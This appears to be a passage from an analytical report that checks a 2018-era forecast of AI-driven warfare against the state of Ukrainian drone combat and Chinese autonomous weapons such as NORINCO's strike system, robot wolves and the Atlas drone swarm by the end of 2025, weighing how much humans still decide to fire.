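Zeng's other prediction, that no people would fight on future battlegrounds, had no date. By the end of 2025 it was far from true in Ukraine, though drones had changed who did the killing and from where. Commanders cited in *Autonomous Systems Wage War* attribute up to 70 to 80% of casualties to drones, most of which had a human pilot.

The closest thing to Zeng's image was an attack near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024. Ukraine sent dozens of ground robots and FPV drones against Russian positions, with no infantry. Some of the ground robots carried machine guns and others cleared mines, and those that weren't destroyed returned to Ukrainian lines. People steered all the robots and drones remotely, so the attack was not autonomous.

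Removing soldiers from direct combat is also the Ukrainian military's stated aim, according to CSIS. The study opens by quoting a captured Russian: "On the battlefield I did not see a single Ukrainian soldier. Only drones." He met Ukrainian soldiers only when he surrendered. But he and many others were on that battlefield. Early in 2025 Russia was still sending small squads across open ground in "wave after wave", as Bondar put it. Drones made being near the front more dangerous, but both sides still needed people there to hold positions and fly the drones.

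The pilots were in danger too. The strike at Borysivka was meant to kill a Russian drone team or drive it out of its warehouse. In December 2025 the Field of Mars, a military cemetery in Lviv, hundreds of kilometres from the front, reached its capacity of almost 1,300 graves. The city opened a second cemetery, which already had 14 graves just before Christmas, according to The New York Times.

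## What had China and NORINCO built by 2025?

By the end of 2025, NORINCO and other Chinese companies had displayed weapons with substantial autonomy, and the PLA had tried some of them in exercises. But there is no public evidence that the PLA had fielded a weapon that uses AI to choose its own targets. China is an important test because Allen presents the forecast as what Zeng expected of his own company and country. China's record is harder to judge than Ukraine's because most of the evidence comes from manufacturers and state media.

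The table shows how far the main systems had progressed by the end of 2025 and which decisions a person still made. A system counts as fielded only if the military has issued it to units for use.

| System | Status at the end of 2025 | What a person still decided |
|---|---|---|
| Blowfish A2, an armed helicopter drone (Ziyan) | Advertised as autonomous; sold to the United Arab Emirates | Unclear |
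| Intelligent Precision Strike System (NORINCO) | Displayed; tested in a PLA exercise | Whether to fire |
| SR5-FL60A, a rocket launcher with loitering munitions (NORINCO) | Displayed | Unclear |
| P60, a self-driving vehicle (Landship, shown by NORINCO) | Displayed | No weapon reported |
| Robot "wolves", armed four-legged robots | Tested in exercises; possibly fielded | General orders to the group; the rest is unclear |
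| Atlas drone swarm (China Electronics Technology Group) | Launch vehicle displayed | Unclear |

### The starting point

Around the time of Zeng's speech, the manufacturer Ziyan made one of the boldest Chinese claims of autonomy about its Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram helicopter drone offered with either missiles or machine guns. Ziyan wrote on its website, which CNAS quotes, that the drone "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including "targeted precision strikes". That could describe a drone that searches for targets by itself, or one that flies to coordinates a person has entered and fires at them.

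Ziyan sold the drone to the United Arab Emirates. In November 2019 the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese companies were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy". Kania thinks he may have had Ziyan in mind. Esper's warning adds little evidence of autonomy, since he was describing what the companies advertised. The sale shows that a foreign customer wanted the drone, but it isn't evidence about the PLA or about how the buyer used it.

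Such claims are hard to check because a drone under remote control can look exactly like one acting by itself, as Kania's 2020 study explains. The PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" in 2011 as a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded one. It had weapons that came close, such as missiles with automatic target recognition, and had reportedly converted old tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy. She thought its capabilities very likely went well beyond what open sources revealed, but warned that some disclosures could be deliberate misdirection.

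### NORINCO's strike system

The NORINCO product closest to Zeng's vision is the Intelligent Precision Strike System, a network of drones, software and weapons that the company displayed at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* describes a PLA exercise in which the system sent out drones and used their live data to build a model of the battlefield. It then tracked targets, drew up strike plans and passed firing information to the weapons. After the first attack, it carried out follow-up strikes.

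NORINCO said in a video at its stand that almost all of this happened autonomously, except for the commands to fire. If so, the system is not a lethal autonomous weapon even under the broad definition, because nothing fires until a person acts. But that person depends heavily on the software, which has found the targets and planned the attack. It is unclear whether an officer approves each target separately or a whole plan at once. An officer with only seconds to approve a long list may do so without properly checking the targets.

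Letting the software also give the firing command would probably be a small technical change. Making it reliable enough to trust with that command would be much harder, because nobody would catch a misidentified vehicle before the system attacked it. The exercise is evidence of testing, but the claim about how much happened autonomously comes from NORINCO's own sales video.

The company made a bolder claim for the SR5-FL60A, which combines a rocket launcher with loitering munitions. Its command and attack drones work together more than 100 kilometres from their controllers. At the same air show, according to Global Times' *Combat system 'combining cluster loitering ammunition with multiple rocket launcher' unveiled* (2024), the NORINCO expert Cheng Ziheng said that the system could observe, orient, decide and act "autonomously" and "without additional support". Taken literally, this describes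 a lethal autonomous weapon, but Cheng may have meant only that the system can find targets with its own drones, without outside help. He did not say who gives the order to attack, and there is no report of the PLA using the system.

Visitors to Zhuhai could also see the Feilong 300A, a drone that stays in the air for up to four hours and attacks ground radars. Like Israel's Harpy, it belongs to a type of weapon that is too old to count towards the forecast.

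### The P60

In February 2025 NORINCO showed a self-driving military vehicle that Reuters called the Norinco P60. It runs on an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In an October 2025 article that TechCentral republished, Reuters said the vehicle could conduct combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour.

Asia Times gives a more modest account of the vehicle's origins. Landship, a Chinese maker of self-driving software, announced the P60 as its own product and said it had shown the vehicle at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. Footage from the fair shows it at NORINCO's stand, labeled CS/VP16B. Landship had combined its civilian driving software with DeepSeek's language model, which was supposed to help the vehicle process information and make decisions in changing surroundings.

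The P60 is evidence that Chinese companies could quickly put a new AI model into a military vehicle, but not that they had built an autonomous weapon, since neither account mentions a weapon. Deciding whom to kill is a different problem from driving, which a large civilian industry is working on.

Landship also published a timetable it had drawn up with a unit of the technology company Huawei. The timetable scheduled tests of DeepSeek-powered drones for September 2025 and their use in identifying camouflaged targets for December. Even if the companies kept to this schedule, the drones would have begun identifying these targets, a basic part of choosing what to attack, only in the last month before the deadline.

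### AI as adviser, not commander

Zeng had also said that AI might replace human-dominated command with an "AI cluster". The systems China had shown by 2025 mostly did the work of a commander's staff. They collected reports, compared plans and recommended which weapon should hit which target. The Intelligent Precision Strike System goes furthest because it also assigns the strikes, but a person still has to release them.

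Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show that the system's assessments were good, and computer scenarios are only as realistic as their programmers' assumptions.

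The PLA has an unusual reason to want such help. It has long complained of "five incapables" among its officers, including difficulty assessing a situation and making decisions independently. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that the PLA might use more advanced AI to compensate for these weaknesses. But an officer who struggles to judge a situation may also struggle to notice when the software is wrong. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that AI cannot take responsibility for actions, so its users must understand its limits and establish who is accountable. This role for AI is still much more limited than the one Zeng described, with AI as the brain and machines as the hand.

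### The wolves and the parade

The robot wolves look more like the weapons Zeng described. DefenseMirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves* (2025) reports that wolves carrying rifles joined soldiers of the PLA's 76th Group Army in a July 2025 exercise, the wolves' first in public. Another exercise, which simulated a landing on Taiwan, combined wolves with FPV drones. iHLS's *AI-Driven “Wolf Robots” Enhance Frontline Operational Capabilities* reports that the wolves in that exercise weighed about 70 kilograms, and that some were set up to attack while others carried ammunition and supplies. China South Industries Group, a state arms company separate from NORINCO, made them. By April 2026, NORINCO was offering its own strike wolf to foreign buyers.

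State television said the robot wolves could approach an enemy stealthily, shoot precisely and replace soldiers in dangerous conditions, according to The Star's *Dogs of war* (2025). But most of the autonomy that Chinese media describe concerns movement. The robots avoid obstacles and coordinate with one another, so one soldier can direct a whole group without steering each robot. The soldier gives commands by voice or with a special glove, according to EMSNow's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations*. None of these reports establishes that the robots decide whom to shoot.

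It is also unclear whether the PLA had fielded the wolves by the deadline. In *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, Younten (2026) used official PLA websites and social media to document four-legged robots in all the major army formations facing India. This is the best evidence of fielding, but it covers both armed wolves and ordinary robot dogs. A month earlier, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) still described the PLA as "testing" four-legged robots for scouting, breaching obstacles and carrying supplies. Some units probably already had robots for scouting and transport while the PLA was still working out how to use the armed ones.

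The wolves also appeared in the military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, together with other unmanned weapons. The PLA's newspaper highlighted the "unmanned intelligent forces" taking part. Before the parade, the *People's Daily* listed three ways the event would show the military's progress with AI: unmanned combat systems, simulations for rehearsing the parade, and AI for registering and monitoring equipment. The parade is good evidence that the hardware exists, but it does not show whether the robots can recognise targets.

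### Drone swarms

A later demonstration of the Atlas drone swarm, made by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, comes closer to a lethal autonomous weapon. The company had displayed the swarm's launch vehicle at Zhuhai in 2024. Each vehicle carries 48 drones and launches one every three seconds, and a single operator can control up to 96 drones.

In March 2026 state television showed a test that CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) calls the first demonstration of the whole process. The system identified the command vehicle among three similar-looking targets on a range, launched its drones and hit the vehicle. An engineer told viewers that the swarm had identified the vehicle autonomously and said, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike."

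Tasks like picking out one vehicle among similar ones separate modern AI weapons from older radar-hunting drones. But this is much easier with three targets on a test range than on a battlefield with civilian traffic, decoys and smoke. The engineer announced the strike after the system had identified the target, so a person may have approved it in between. The footage also appeared almost three months after the deadline.

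Hongshan, a swarm system from another state-owned company, focused on coordinated flight when it first appeared at the 2024 air show. Flying in formation without collisions is difficult and useful, but it does not make a swarm an autonomous weapon. The company planned to show a version with broader combat functions in December 2026, according to *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026).

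### What the PLA was buying and writing about

The evidence from less public sources is similar. For an October 2025 article, Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Two dozen of the tenders and patents concerned efforts to make drones recognise and track targets and work together with little human intervention. In November 2024 the PLA had asked for AI-powered robot dogs that could scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them. It also could not establish that all the products in the documents existed. The records are good evidence that the PLA wanted these systems, but much weaker evidence that it had them.

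Wang and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in PLA-linked Chinese journals and newspapers. Many of the articles discussed using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The researchers found only conceptual discussion of using AI for faster decisions in combat and for teamwork between unmanned weapons, with no concrete applications or published results. However, PLA units across China reported using AI to manage warehouses.

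The lack of published applications seems to contradict the account of NORINCO's system in a PLA exercise, but the PLA may not write about such tests in its journals. Chinese media cover AI in logistics in much more depth than AI in weapons, and warehouses are less secret. The lack of published applications is therefore weak evidence that the PLA had not fielded such systems widely.

The obstacles that Chinese military researchers describe are more telling, because the researchers have little reason to invent them. They say they lack realistic data on underwater and air combat, and propose to fill the gaps with simulated data. They also worry that an enemy could fool AI with fake signals, and that officers do not understand the technology well enough to use it. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024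 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

### Who gives the order to fire

Chinese defence leaders have publicly committed to keeping weapons under human control, according to Reuters. The pledge could mean that a person approves every shot or only that someone can switch the weapon off. Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons that would clarify which was meant.

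Some officers write as if human control will eventually become a hindrance. Gao and Chen, from an air defence brigade, described a future system that would assign strikes by itself, "autonomously closing the kill chain". Major General Zeng Haiqing, not to be confused with NORINCO's Zeng Yi, expects cheap unmanned weapons to divide up tasks among themselves and overwhelm an enemy's defences. These are hopes for future weapons, and they are hard to reconcile with the leaders' pledge. NORINCO's video, which leaves the firing command to people, is more specific than either, but NORINCO sells to foreign armies and could change that feature for a customer.

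At the Xiangshan Forum in September 2025, seven years after Zeng's speech, You Guangrong of the PLA's Academy of Military Science was more cautious than Zeng had been. He called for countries to work together on governing AI and said that technology "should not create threats" (Li, 2025, *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance*).

### Weapons without a war

The PLA may have autonomous weapons that it has never shown, and some of those companies advertise may be less autonomous than they sound. In Ukraine, analysts can take apart a captured drone and check whether it has a radio link. Nobody outside China has had a similar chance to examine these weapons, because the PLA has not used them in a major war.

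The lack of a war also slows development. Ukrainian companies can learn within weeks that a jammer has defeated their drone, while Chinese engineers depend on exercises against opponents designed by their own side. The PLA seems to be looking for experience abroad. In July 2026 *The Economist* reported, citing people familiar with European intelligence, that Chinese soldiers had trained in drone and urban warfare at a Russian base near Volgograd. ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026) notes that the base belongs to a Russian army that has fought extensively in Ukraine.
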